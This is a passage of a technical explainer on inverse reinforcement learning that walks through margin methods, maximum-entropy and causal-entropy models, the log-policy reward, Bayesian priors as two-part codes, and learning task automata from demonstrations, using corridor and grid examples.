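| 1.62 to 1.80 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.80 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 6.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 6.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With little or no penalty, the solution assigns negative rewards to four rooms and a positive reward to the fifth. As λ grows, the negative rewards become zero one at a time, and over a wide range of λ the programme returns exactly the charger's reward. Above λ = 6.88, the solution is the zero reward again.

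In all cases, not just corridors, Zhu and colleagues prove that there is a threshold for λ at or above which the zero reward is a solution. They suggest setting λ just below the threshold to get the simplest reward function that isn't zero. Their program finds this value by bisection, lowering λ when the answer is zero and raising it when it isn't. The programmer stops there because favouring simplicity any further would give the zero reward, which nobody wants, and not because of anything in the expert's behaviour.

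The heuristics also select one reward function when the evidence is consistent with several, and the selection can be wrong. If the robot's real reward were the number of the room it is in, it would still always go right, and the programme would still return a reward of 1 in room 5 for most values of λ below the threshold. A biologist relying on that result would be wrong about the robot's reward in rooms 1 to 4.

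The penalty is an early form of the preference for short descriptions, but it doesn't measure length in bits. A reward of 0.5 in one room incurs half the penalty of a reward of 1 there, although writing 0.5 takes no fewer bits. The penalty also treats each state separately, so it ignores patterns across states. In a corridor of a million rooms, a very short program can describe "1 in every even-numbered room", but the penalty for that reward is 500,000. The penalty for a reward of 1 in each of ten rooms scattered at random is only 10, though that reward takes longer to describe.

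### Tests on grids and a hill

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small problems, including a 5 by 5 grid in which the agent starts in the lower left corner and has to reach the upper right one. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The Gradient reproduces their plots for this kind of problem, in which the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ grows. The programmer Shaz-5 repeated the grid experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and reports that the recovered reward closely approximated the true one, but gives no measure of how close.

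Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test on a 16 by 16 grid with five actions, including staying put, a 10% chance of a random move, and λ = 2. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 would mean that the two were identical up to scale. They add that a random reward should score around 0, but this holds only for rewards that are negative about as often as they are positive. Two lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the range in the paper's plot of the results, already score about 0.75.

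The optimal policy computed from the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of the states. The constraints require the expert's action to be optimal in every state, so unless rounding errors caused the disagreement, the remaining 6%, about 15 cells, must be ties, where another action is as good as the expert's under the recovered reward. Maximising the total margin doesn't prevent ties, because a large margin in some states can make up for no margin in others.

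Ng and Russell's other well-known test was the mountain-car problem, in which a car with a weak engine must leave a valley by rocking back and forth to build up speed. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, which vary continuously, so there are infinitely many constraints. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the algorithm for this case checks the constraints only at a sample of states and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. It also penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, in case no weighted sum of the features makes the expert optimal.

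The soft penalty matters because setting every weight to zero always satisfies the strict condition. If the chosen features can't express what the expert wants, or the expert makes mistakes, a strict learner may return zero weights, implying that the expert is indifferent, when in fact the learner's assumptions were wrong.

The same problem arises when animals in behavioural experiments pursue several goals in turn. Zhu and colleagues built an artificial example, a "greedy snake" that chases a reward around a 48 by 48 grid. Each time the snake reaches the reward, a new one appears elsewhere. Over 2,022 actions the reward moved 48 times, so the snake often moved in opposite directions from the same cell. They split the recording at each change of reward and applied the optimality condition only to the states visited within each piece. This recovered every reward location, and the resulting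 policies matched 94% of the snake's actions.

The test was easy, however, because Zhu and colleagues gave the program the times of the changes. Each piece ends when the snake reaches its reward, so anyone could find the reward by looking at the last cell. A biologist would first have to work out when the animal's goal changed.

### Margins that grow with the mistake

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, also use margins, but they compare whole policies and require a larger margin over worse ones. They applied this to route planning for outdoor robots. The learner gets maps with features such as slope and vegetation, and a path that a teacher has drawn on each. It looks for feature weights that make the best path resemble the teacher's.

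A loss function L measures how far a path departs from the teacher's, for instance by counting the cells it visits that the teacher's path doesn't. If f(y) is the total of each feature along path y, the learner requires

w · f(teacher's path) + ζ ≥ w · f(y) + L(y) for every path y,

where w is the list of weights and ζ, called slack, is the amount by which the weights may fall short. The learner minimises the squared length of w plus a charge for slack. The slack allows for a teacher who isn't quite optimal under any choice of weights.

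If all the weights are zero, the left side is just ζ and the right side is the loss of y. If some path visits 20 cells that the teacher avoided, ζ has to be at least 20. The zero reward is still allowed, but it now incurs a penalty for permitting a path so unlike the teacher's. Exact optimality imposed no such penalty. The size of the penalty depends on the loss function, which the designer has to choose. Ratliff and colleagues found that a smoothed loss, which penalises paths close to the teacher's less, worked somewhat better than counting cells.

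To find the weights, their algorithm plans a path under the current reward plus a bonus for departing from the teacher, then compares that path's features with those of the teacher's path. It shifts the weights towards the teacher's features and repeats. In one experiment, it learned to keep to the road from one example path and to travel more stealthily from another, both in a part of the map it hadn't seen in training. The evidence is a set of pictures of the robot's routes. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to imitate a teacher, and had no true reward function to recover.

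### Matching features without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm only has to match the expert's discounted feature totals, not recover the reward function. It starts with an arbitrary policy and then repeats three steps.

1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead over every policy found so far.
2. Stop if that lead is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for those weights and add it to the collection.

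In an example with the five-room corridor, every demonstration starts in room 3 and the first policy is "always go left". In discounted steps, the expert spends 1 in room 3, 0.9 in room 4 and 8.1 in room 5, while the first policy spends 1 in room 3, 0.9 in room 2 and 8.1 in room 1. The weights that separate the two most are about −0.70, −0.08, 0, 0.08 and 0.70 for rooms 1 to 5. "Always go right" is optimal for these weights and matches the expert perfectly, so the algorithm stops.

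The guessed reward penalises room 1 as heavily as it rewards room 5, although the expert never went near room 1 and showed no particular dislike of it. Room 1 gets −0.70 because the first policy happened to spend its time there, and a different starting policy could have led to a different guess.

The zero reward does no harm here because the algorithm produces a collection of policies without needing a final reward function. If no one is available to pick a policy, Abbeel and Ng have the agent draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature totals close to the expert's. Zhu and colleagues observe that the reward function is only a by-product of such methods, and that some don't return one at all.

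*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses degenerate constant rewards by adding a term to the agent's objective that depends on the policy itself. Because this term is strongly convex, each reward has only one optimal policy. If the term favours randomness, for example, the optimal policy under a constant reward is to choose every action equally often, so a constant reward no longer explains a robot that always goes right.

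## How maximum entropy turns a reward into a prediction

If a reward function implies a partly random policy, an observer can score the reward function by the probability that policy gives to what the agent did. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built such a model to fix a weakness in Abbeel and Ng's method, which gave no rule for choosing among the many policies and mixtures of policies that can match an expert's feature totals.

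### One distribution out of many

Ziebart and colleagues assign a probability P(ζ) to every path ζ, where a path is a whole sequence of states and actions. If f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals and f̃ is their average over the demonstrations, the probabilities must satisfy

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃.

Many distributions satisfy this. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would favour some paths over others without a basis in the features.

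Finding this distribution takes one line of calculus. Attach multipliers θ to the matching condition and λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, then set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + λ = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all paths. The product θ · f(ζ) is the path's reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The derivation does not assume that the agent maximises anything. The reward weights θ enter as multipliers, which measure how far the distribution must lean towards each feature to match the demonstrations.

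The unreliable robot made 90 of its 100 moves to the right. If the only feature is the number of times it chose "right", the maximum-entropy distribution makes its choices independent, and it chooses "right" each time with probability e^θ/(e^θ + 1). This probability equals 0.9 when θ = ln 9, so the inferred reward is about 2.2 for each choice of "right".

The same weights maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-probability of a demonstrated path is

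L(θ) = θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ),

and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals that the model expects. At θ = 0 the model expects 50 moves to the right, so the gradient is 90 − 50 = 40 and the learner raises θ. At θ = ln 9 the gradient is zero. L has no false peaks, so a learner that follows the gradient will not get stuck at a poor fit. At the peak the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

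A sequence of 100 two-way choices has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, too many to list. The algorithm instead works backward to add up the weights of all paths from each state, which gives the action probabilities, and then forward to calculate the expected number of visits to each state.

### Entropy as code length

A path with probability P(ζ) takes −log₂ P(ζ) bits to describe, so raising the likelihood of the demonstrations is the same as shortening their description. Under the inferred reward, the unreliable robot's record still takes 47 bits, as before.

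Maximum entropy also gives a guarantee about future behaviour. Gleave and Toyer describe it as a game in which an adversary chooses the true distribution from those consistent with the data. The maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected code length. Under this model, the code length of a path ζ is ln Z(θ) − θ · f(ζ), in units of about 1.44 bits, and depends on the path only through its features. Every distribution that matches f̃ therefore gives the same expected code length, which is the model's entropy. An observer who uses a different code could do worse, because the adversary can choose the maximum-entropy distribution, and no code for that distribution has an average length below its entropy.

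Suppose a second robot makes all 100 moves to the right on nine days out of ten and all 100 to the left on the tenth. It also averages 90 moves to the right, and the model again uses 47 bits a day on average. A code designed for this robot would need about half a bit a day, but it would have no codeword for the first robot's record.

The guarantee covers only the patterns the features capture. A third robot that turns left on every tenth move also takes 47 bits per 100 moves under this model, although a one-line program generates its whole record.

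### When the dynamics are random

In a noisy environment, the path depends on chance as well as the agent's actions. Ziebart and colleagues accounted for this in 2008 by multiplying each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions, assuming that random transitions have little effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer show what goes wrong with an example from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster the other half. Suppose the goal is worth 2 by the shortcut and 1 by the long path, and the disaster is worth −100. Reaching the goal by the shortcut has weight ½e² ≈ 3.7 and the long path has weight e ≈ 2.7, while the disaster has almost none. The model therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut 58% of the time, although the shortcut's expected reward is −49. The 50% chance of success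 reduces the weight of reaching the goal by the shortcut only as much as subtracting ln 2, or about 0.69, from its reward would.

Ziebart's solution, published in 2010, was to maximise causal entropy instead:

E[ −Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes them. The entropy of whole paths also includes the randomness of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. When transitions are deterministic, maximising either entropy gives the same result.

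The resulting policy follows from working backwards. At the last step, the agent chooses probabilities to maximise Σ π(a | s)(R(s, a) − ln π(a | s)), its expected reward plus entropy. The best choice makes π(a | s) proportional to exp R(s, a), and the maximum is ln Σ exp R(s, a). Each earlier step has the same form, except that the reward now includes the value of what follows. For a task that never ends, this gives the soft Bellman equations:

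Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), where the sum runs over the actions

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ).

The maximum entropy model replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smoother function that also depends on the values of the other actions. An action's value, Q, is averaged over chance outcomes before an exponential converts it into a probability, so the model doesn't assume the agent can choose how chance events turn out. In the example, the shortcut has Q = −49 and the long path has Q = 1, so the model predicts that the agent takes the shortcut less than once in 10²¹ attempts.

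In the two-room corridor, with a reward of 1 in room 2, none in room 1 and γ = 0.9, the soft value of room 2 is exactly 1 higher than that of room 1. In both rooms, the Q of "right" is therefore 0.9 higher than the Q of "left", and the robot goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)), or about 71%.

### The zero reward as random behaviour

If every state offers the same number of actions, the zero reward makes all the soft values equal, so the model predicts that actions are chosen uniformly at random. For the robot that always goes right, the model gives each move a probability of 1/2, so recording 100 moves takes 100 bits, the same as without a model.

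On the 8 by 8 grid, a shortest route from the bottom left corner to the charger has 14 moves, which take 28 bits to encode under the zero reward. A large penalty for every step before the charger makes the 3,432 shortest routes almost equally likely and all others very unlikely, so the same route takes about 11.7 bits. The penalty saves about 16 bits, and the remaining 11.7 specify which of the shortest routes the robot took.

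The condition about the number of actions matters when a task can end. If the charger ends the task, the robot has no more choices there and collects no more entropy. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of zero, the model predicts that the robot will almost never enter the charger. In the 2008 version, with no limit on path length, a zero reward on this grid gives no prediction, because infinitely many paths would have to be equally likely.

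A learner can still return the zero reward for behaviour that is far from random. The gradient at θ = 0 is the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected totals under random behaviour, so the learner stays at zero whenever the two agree. A robot that alternates between right and left makes 50 of its 100 moves to the right, the same as a random robot's average. If the only feature counts moves to the right, the learner returns zero. Under exact optimality, the zero reward would count as a perfect explanation. Under maximum entropy, the record still takes 100 bits to encode, which shows the observer that the reward explains none of the behaviour.

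An expert that never varies causes the opposite problem. For the robot that always goes right, a larger θ always fits better, so no finite reward maximizes the likelihood.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS recordings of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The model treated over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. The reward used 22 features for the miles driven on each category of road and the number of turns of each kind. All trips shared one set of weights, although each had its own destination.

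Each model received a trip's start and destination and predicted the route. Three baselines were the fastest route, maximum margin planning, and an action-based model, which gave each turn a probability proportional to the exponential of the value of the best route after it. Ziebart and colleagues tested both the action-based model's most likely route and the route with the highest learned reward.

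| Model | Average share of distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, but it led the action-based model by only one to three percentage points. On average, its predictions matched 78.79% of a route's distance, and only 53% of the predicted routes matched the driver's for at least 90% of the distance. Rawat and Rust's description of the result as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths is therefore inaccurate.

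The last column is the closest to a test of compression. If the logarithms are natural, encoding a route took about 9.9 bits under maximum entropy and 11.4 under the action-based model. With an average of three possible transitions per segment, random turning would take about 1.6 bits per segment, or 16 bits for the shortest trips in the data, which had ten segments. Part of this saving comes from knowing the destination and considering only reasonably good routes, not from the 22 weights. It is also unclear which trips these figures describe, since the paper's text refers to the training set and its table to withheld paths.

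The action-based model does worse partly because it divides probability one junction at a time. In an example from the paper, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model gives each first road half the probability, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Maximum entropy gives each route 1/3, but this result depends on how the map divides roads into routes. If a mapmaker counted two parallel lanes of the separate route as different paths, the same drivers would be predicted to take that route with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3.

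### The log-policy reward

Although the zero reward no longer fits everything, every policy that gives each action some probability still has a trivial explanation. The reward is the logarithm of the policy:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s).

To check it, suppose that the soft value V is 0 in every state. Then Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + γ · 0 = ln π(a | s). The second soft Bellman equation gives V(s) = ln Σ π(a | s) = ln 1 = 0, as supposed, and the third gives exactly π. This is the only solution when γ is less than 1. It holds for any dynamics, because every next state has the same value.

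*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward maximises the likelihood when nothing else restricts the reward function. Rawat and Rust call it the "trivial estimator". It can also arise in practice from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's and uses part of the classifier as a reward function. Gleave and Toyer show that, in the basic form of this method, that part equals the logarithm of the expert's policy once training has succeeded.

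For the unreliable robot, the log-policy reward is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for "right" and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for "left". These differ by 2.2, the reward per rightward choice that maximum entropy gave earlier. The log-policy reward for an action is minus the number of nats needed to encode it. This reward penalises unpredictability, and the entropy bonus offsets the penalty exactly, so the agent's soft value is always zero.

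The old policy-copying reward does not reproduce a policy in this model. With four actions, a reward of 1 for the copied action gives it a probability of only 48%, and raising that probability above 99.9% takes a reward of just over 8. The log-policy reward gets every probability right, but like the copying reward it is no shorter than the policy, because short programs convert between the policy and the reward. On the 8 by 8 grid, a policy with its own random probabilities in each of the 63 cells takes 189 numbers to write down, and so does its log-policy reward.

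The log-policy reward carries some information about preferences if the agent behaves as the model assumes. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, under the same dynamics and discount factor, the log-policy reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does. In the corridor with two rooms, the true reward makes "always go right" worth 9 more than "always go left". The robot goes right 71% of the time, so its log-policy reward is −0.34 for "right" and −1.24 for "left". The difference is 0.9 per step, and its discounted sum is also 9. Every other reward that produces the same policy is the log-policy reward plus potential shaping, which doesn't change the difference in value between policies.

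### Strong preferences or steady hands

So far the model has assumed a fixed amount of randomness. A more general version has a rationality parameter β, which sets how strongly the agent favours higher reward:

π(a | s) = exp( β(Q(s, a) − V(s)) ), with V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a)).

Multiplying both soft Bellman equations by β shows that βQ and βV solve the original equations for the reward βR, so only the product βR affects behaviour. In the corridor with two rooms, a robot with a reward of 5 for the charger and β = 1 goes right 98.9% of the time, and so does a robot with a reward of 1 and β = 5. In this model, no amount of recorded behaviour can show whether a robot has a larger reward or is less prone to mistakes for a given reward.

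Rescaling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, so an engineer can usually ignore the scale. A biologist comparing how much two animals want food can't, because the animal that goes to the food more reliably may just be more careful. Random behaviour is similarly ambiguous, because it fits an agent with zero reward, which wants nothing, but as β approaches 0 it also fits an agent with any preferences and no ability to act on them.

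### The same equations in economics

Economists derived the same equations from different assumptions. In 1987 John Rust published a model of a maintenance manager who decides when to replace bus engines. As Rawat and Rust explain in their 2026 survey, the person in such a model always takes the best action, but the observer cannot see part of the reward. The total reward for action a is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random shock that the person sees before choosing. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, the choice probabilities and the soft Bellman equations are exactly those of maximum causal entropy. The spread of the shocks corresponds to 1/β.

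The two fields interpret the randomness differently. In Rust's model, the entropy term is the average of the rewards that the observer can't see. In inverse reinforcement learning, it is a preference for varied behaviour or, as Gleave and Toyer put it, a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices. The interpretation changes what a zero reward means. In Rust's model, someone whose visible reward is zero may still have strong preferences every day, for reasons that don't appear in the data.

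Many rewards can explain the same policy, so economists choose one by adding an assumption called a normalisation. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities and a reward table has |S||A| entries, so one extra condition per state is enough. Usually, the economist takes the reward for one action, called the anchor action, as known, such as 0 for doing nothing. Rawat and Rust describe two recent methods that depend on such a choice. GLADIUS, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses an anchor action in each state. Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting to 0 in their 2026 study of people reading serial fiction.

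*Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows the condition to fix the average reward in each state under any chosen mix of actions. Its method, GenPQR, trains a classifier to predict the agent's actions, which gives the log-policy reward, and then uses regression to find the shaping that satisfies the condition. In simulations with 200 recorded trajectories and a rarely used anchor action, GenPQR had a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 2.60 for an earlier method, DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor action, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. The anchor action's true reward was 0 in these simulations, so they test the method only when its assumption is true.

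Data other than choices can replace the assumption. In another simulation, GenPQR also received records of the rewards that agents had obtained in various states, without the actions that led to them. Its error was 0.21 with 5,000 of these trajectories, compared with 0.44 with the anchor action alone.

Rawat and Rust warn that a false normalisation gives false rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. In the corridor with two rooms, for example, the robot's true reward is 1 for being in room 2, whatever it does there. Suppose an observer knows that the robot goes right 71% of the time and assumes that "left" has a reward of 0 in both rooms. The only reward that fits is 0.9 for choosing "right", wherever the robot is. An observer who assumes instead that the reward depends only on the room correctly infers from the same data that room 2 is worth 1 more than room 1.

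## Charging for the reward as well as for the behaviour

If an observer scores rewards only by how well they predict behaviour, the log-policy reward always does at least as well as any other, because the score ignores the bits needed to state it. A two-part code counts those bits. With a reward function R as the hypothesis and the demonstrations D as the data, the observer picks the R with the smallest total:

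L(R) + L(D | R).

The first term depends on the code the observer has chosen for reward functions. The second is the code length from the maximum-entropy model, −log₂ P(D | R).

### The most probable reward

Minimising this total finds the most probable reward given the demonstrations. A code for reward functions acts as a prior that gives R probability 2^(−L(R)). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of R given the demonstrations is proportional to 2^(−L(R)) × P(D | R). Taking −log₂ of this product gives the total, L(R) + L(D | R).

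*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) puts the problem in this form, using probabilities instead of bits. It treats each observed action as evidence about the reward. The probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a, R)), where α is a rationality parameter and Q* is the value, under reward R, of taking a in s and acting optimally from then on.

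"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggests several priors, each of which corresponds to a code. A uniform prior gives every reward table a codeword of the same length, so a table of zeros takes as many bits as a table of random numbers. Under a Laplacian prior, the length grows in proportion to the absolute size of the rewards, as the penalty λ does. For planning problems, the paper suggests a prior with peaks at the lowest and highest rewards, which gives a short codeword to a table with a few goals and low rewards elsewhere. For adventure games about finding treasure in a dungeon, it uses a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, because these states may differ only in a detail that doesn't matter, such as whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

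They also state, without proof, that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy.

Their printed formula for the posterior is wrong because it treats a total that depends on the reward as a constant. Each action's probability has to be divided by this total so that the probabilities in a state sum to 1. Taken literally, with a uniform prior, the formula gives the highest probability to the largest allowed reward in every state, which is a constant reward and explains none of the behaviour. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) uses the correct total in each state, so a constant reward again predicts random actions.

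Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average reward, weighted by probability, over the most probable one, because the posterior usually has several peaks. They prove that the average reward's optimal policy has the smallest expected loss. They estimate the average by sampling, using a random walk through reward tables that spends more time at the more probable ones. But the average may not have a short description, even if every candidate reward does. If the charger could be in any of 64 cells, each candidate reward takes 6 bits to state, while stating the average requires listing 64 probabilities.

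The average reward can also fail to reproduce the behaviour it was inferred from. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row, where the expert's best action is always to try to move right. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the average reward makes a different action optimal in the leftmost state. The most probable reward gives the correct action in every state.

Choi and Kim show that several earlier algorithms also find the most probable reward, each with its own prior and measure of fit. Four of the five they list, including maximum entropy, use a uniform prior, so they ignore a reward's length when comparing rewards. Later work often does the same. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, uses a uniform prior but notes that other priors could encode knowledge about the task.

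Choi and Kim's experiments show how much the prior can matter. On a 24 by 24 grid with 36 reward weights, their method with a uniform prior returned weights at a distance of 4.45 from the true ones. With the Gaussian prior that had generated the true weights, the distance was 0.83. Weights of zero would have been at most about 1.9 away, closer than those found with the uniform prior, though some of the distance may be a harmless difference in scale. The resulting policies were about equally good, with losses of 0.13 and 0.16.

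### A path across the grid

To apply the two-part code to the 8 by 8 grid, suppose that a robot starts in the bottom left corner, makes 14 moves and ends in the top right corner. We can compare three rewards: zero, a reward for ending in a particular cell, and a reward for copying this exact path. The last two are large enough that the robot almost always earns them.

| Reward | Bits for the reward | Bits for the path | Total |
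|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Ending in the goal cell | 6 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| Copying the path | 28 | 0 | 28 |

The goal reward wins by more than 10 bits, even though it still needs 11.7 to pick out one of the 3,432 shortest routes. The copying reward only moves the 28 bits from the second part to the first. (A complete code would also need a bit or two to say which kind of reward follows, but this doesn't change the winner.)

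More demonstrations can change which reward gives the shorter total description. If the robot takes a different shortest route every time, each demonstration adds 11.7 bits under the goal reward and 28 bits under the copying reward, which needs a new path. But if the robot repeats its first route exactly, the copying reward gives the shorter description from the second demonstration on, with a total of 28 bits against 29.5 after two demonstrations. The goal reward doesn't explain why the robot never varies its route, so the same choice has to be encoded each time. A reward that specified both the goal and a preferred route would avoid this repetition, but would take more bits to describe.

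For a robot that moves at random, the zero reward usually gives the shortest combined description of reward and behaviour. The observer can always name the cell where the robot stopped as its goal, which takes 6 bits. This shortens the description of the behaviour by −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability that random moves end in that cell. Averaged over random walks, this saving is the entropy of the final cell, which can't exceed 6 bits because there are only 64 cells, so naming a goal doesn't shorten the total description on average. Occasionally the robot ends in an unlikely cell and appears to have a goal, but naming that goal shortens the total by 10 bits or more in less than one in a thousand walks.

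The zero reward now serves as the hypothesis that the robot has no goal, and any other reward has to give a shorter combined description of the reward and the behaviour than the zero reward does.

### What the total leaves out

The total is 17.7 bits only if the reader already knows how strongly the robot favours reward. If ending in the goal cell is worth 1 and the rationality parameter β is 1, the goal reward shortens the description of the path by just 1.4 bits compared with the zero reward. The total is then 32.6 bits, which is longer than the total for the zero reward. If ending in the goal cell is worth 20, the robot reaches the goal almost every time. Choosing this value from a list of 32 takes 5 bits, which raises the total to 22.7. Ramachandran and Amir mention that their rationality parameter could have its own probability distribution, but they treat it as given for simplicity.

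The comparison also leaves out the bits needed to describe the planner and the map. This favours the goal reward, because a reader can decode random moves without them. Suppose they take 1,000 bits together. The goal reward saves 16.3 bits on each path, so it takes 62 demonstrations to make up for them. If the reader uses the same planner for many robots, the number of bits it adds per robot can be small.

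*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) assumes in its simplest version that the dynamics and discount factor are known, but notes that a learner could put a prior on them too. The length of a two-part code would then include the bits needed to describe the dynamics and discount factor as well as the reward.

### Tasks as sets of acceptable paths

The fullest implementation of the two-part code came from a Berkeley group, which replaced numerical rewards with tasks that an agent either completes or fails. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) define a task as a set of acceptable paths. The reward is 1 if the agent's whole path belongs to the set and 0 otherwise.

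This simplifies the maximum-entropy model. If dynamics are deterministic, for example, all acceptable paths are equally likely, and so are all unacceptable ones. Only two numbers matter for the score: the fraction p of demonstrations that complete the task, and the probability q that random actions would complete it. The average number of bits that the task saves per demonstration, compared with random action, is

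p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If a demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time at a task that random actions complete 1% of the time, each demonstration gives about 5.5 bits. If random actions succeed half the time, it gives only about 0.5. The task "anything goes" accepts every path, so it has p = q = 1, scores 0, and plays the same role as the zero reward.

The formula gives the same score to a task and its opposite, since failing at one means succeeding at the other. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as random actions would, which rules out one of the two.

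They also prove that if two tasks accept the same demonstrations and one is contained in the other, the narrower one scores at least as well. With no limit on the candidates, the set containing only the demonstrations would therefore score highest. For the path across the grid, this set scores 28 bits, against 16.3 for reaching the goal. This is the copying reward again, and it scores so well because the score doesn't count the bits needed to state the task.

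The experiment avoided this by using a short list of candidate rules. A robot on a coloured grid had to reach a yellow charging tile without touching red lava. If it stepped into blue water, it also had to dry off on a brown tile before charging. The robot started with the rules about lava and charging, and had to infer the rule about water from five demonstrations. A small grammar generated 930 candidates, so specifying any one of them takes the same log₂ 930, or about 10 bits.

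The algorithm found the intended rule in about 95 seconds. The slow step is computing q, which it did for only 172 of the candidates because it could skip any rule that a narrower one had already beaten. This is good evidence that the search works, but much of the compression was already built into the grammar, which could express the right rule in a few symbols but not a list of the five demonstrations.

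### Tasks that need memory

A reward that depends only on the robot's present cell can't express the rule about water. Charging is good if the robot is dry and bad if it is wet, but the charger is the same cell in both cases. Adding one bit for "wet" to the state solves the problem if the learner has prior knowledge that wetness matters. Without that knowledge, the learner could add the whole history instead, but four actions give 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, possible histories after 14 moves.

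An automaton is a compact way to describe memory. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them when it reads a symbol, in this case the colour of the tile. If the water task ends at the charger, four internal states are enough: dry, wet, charged and failed. Blue takes the automaton from dry to wet, and brown takes it back. Yellow takes it from dry to charged, but from wet to failed.

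Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, look for an automaton φ that minimises

size(φ) + θ · h(φ).

The size is the number of bits in a binary description of the automaton. The surprise h(φ) is the negative logarithm of the probability that a maximum-entropy agent pursuing φ would produce the demonstrations, and θ is a weight, set to 1 in the experiments. This objective is almost exactly the two-part code. However, surprise is measured with natural logarithms and size in bits, so θ = 1 makes each bit of the automaton count as 1.44 bits, and the method favours simple tasks slightly more than the two-part code would.

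There are infinitely many automata and no gradient to follow from one to the next. The DISS method turns the search into a series of easier problems, each of which is to find a small automaton that accepts some example paths and rejects others. It repeats three steps.

1. Propose a small automaton that agrees with the examples collected so far. At the start there are none.
2. Compute how an agent pursuing that task would behave, and find a point where the demonstrator did something surprising.
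3. Sample a path that leaves the demonstration at that point, and add it as an example with the opposite label from the one that the current automaton gives it.

In the main DISS example, the robot slips into the water and detours to the drying tile before heading for the charger. This detour would be surprising if its task were only to avoid lava and recharge, because a direct route was available. DISS therefore labels the direct route as unacceptable. The next automaton has to reject that route while accepting other ways to charge, and one of the simplest ways to do this is to require drying off first. To avoid getting stuck on a bad guess, DISS sometimes keeps a worse candidate, and every ten iterations it returns to one of the best so far.

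DISS was tested on an 8 by 8 grid where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32. In the first experiment, it received two complete demonstrations and could choose any automaton that reads the four colours. It learned that the robot must dry off between touching water and reaching the charger. Around iteration 15, it also learned that touching lava makes the attempt fail permanently, which greatly improved the score. In the second experiment, it was given the rules about lava and charging, along with one unfinished demonstration. It took fewer than six iterations to find a probable automaton that included the drying rule.

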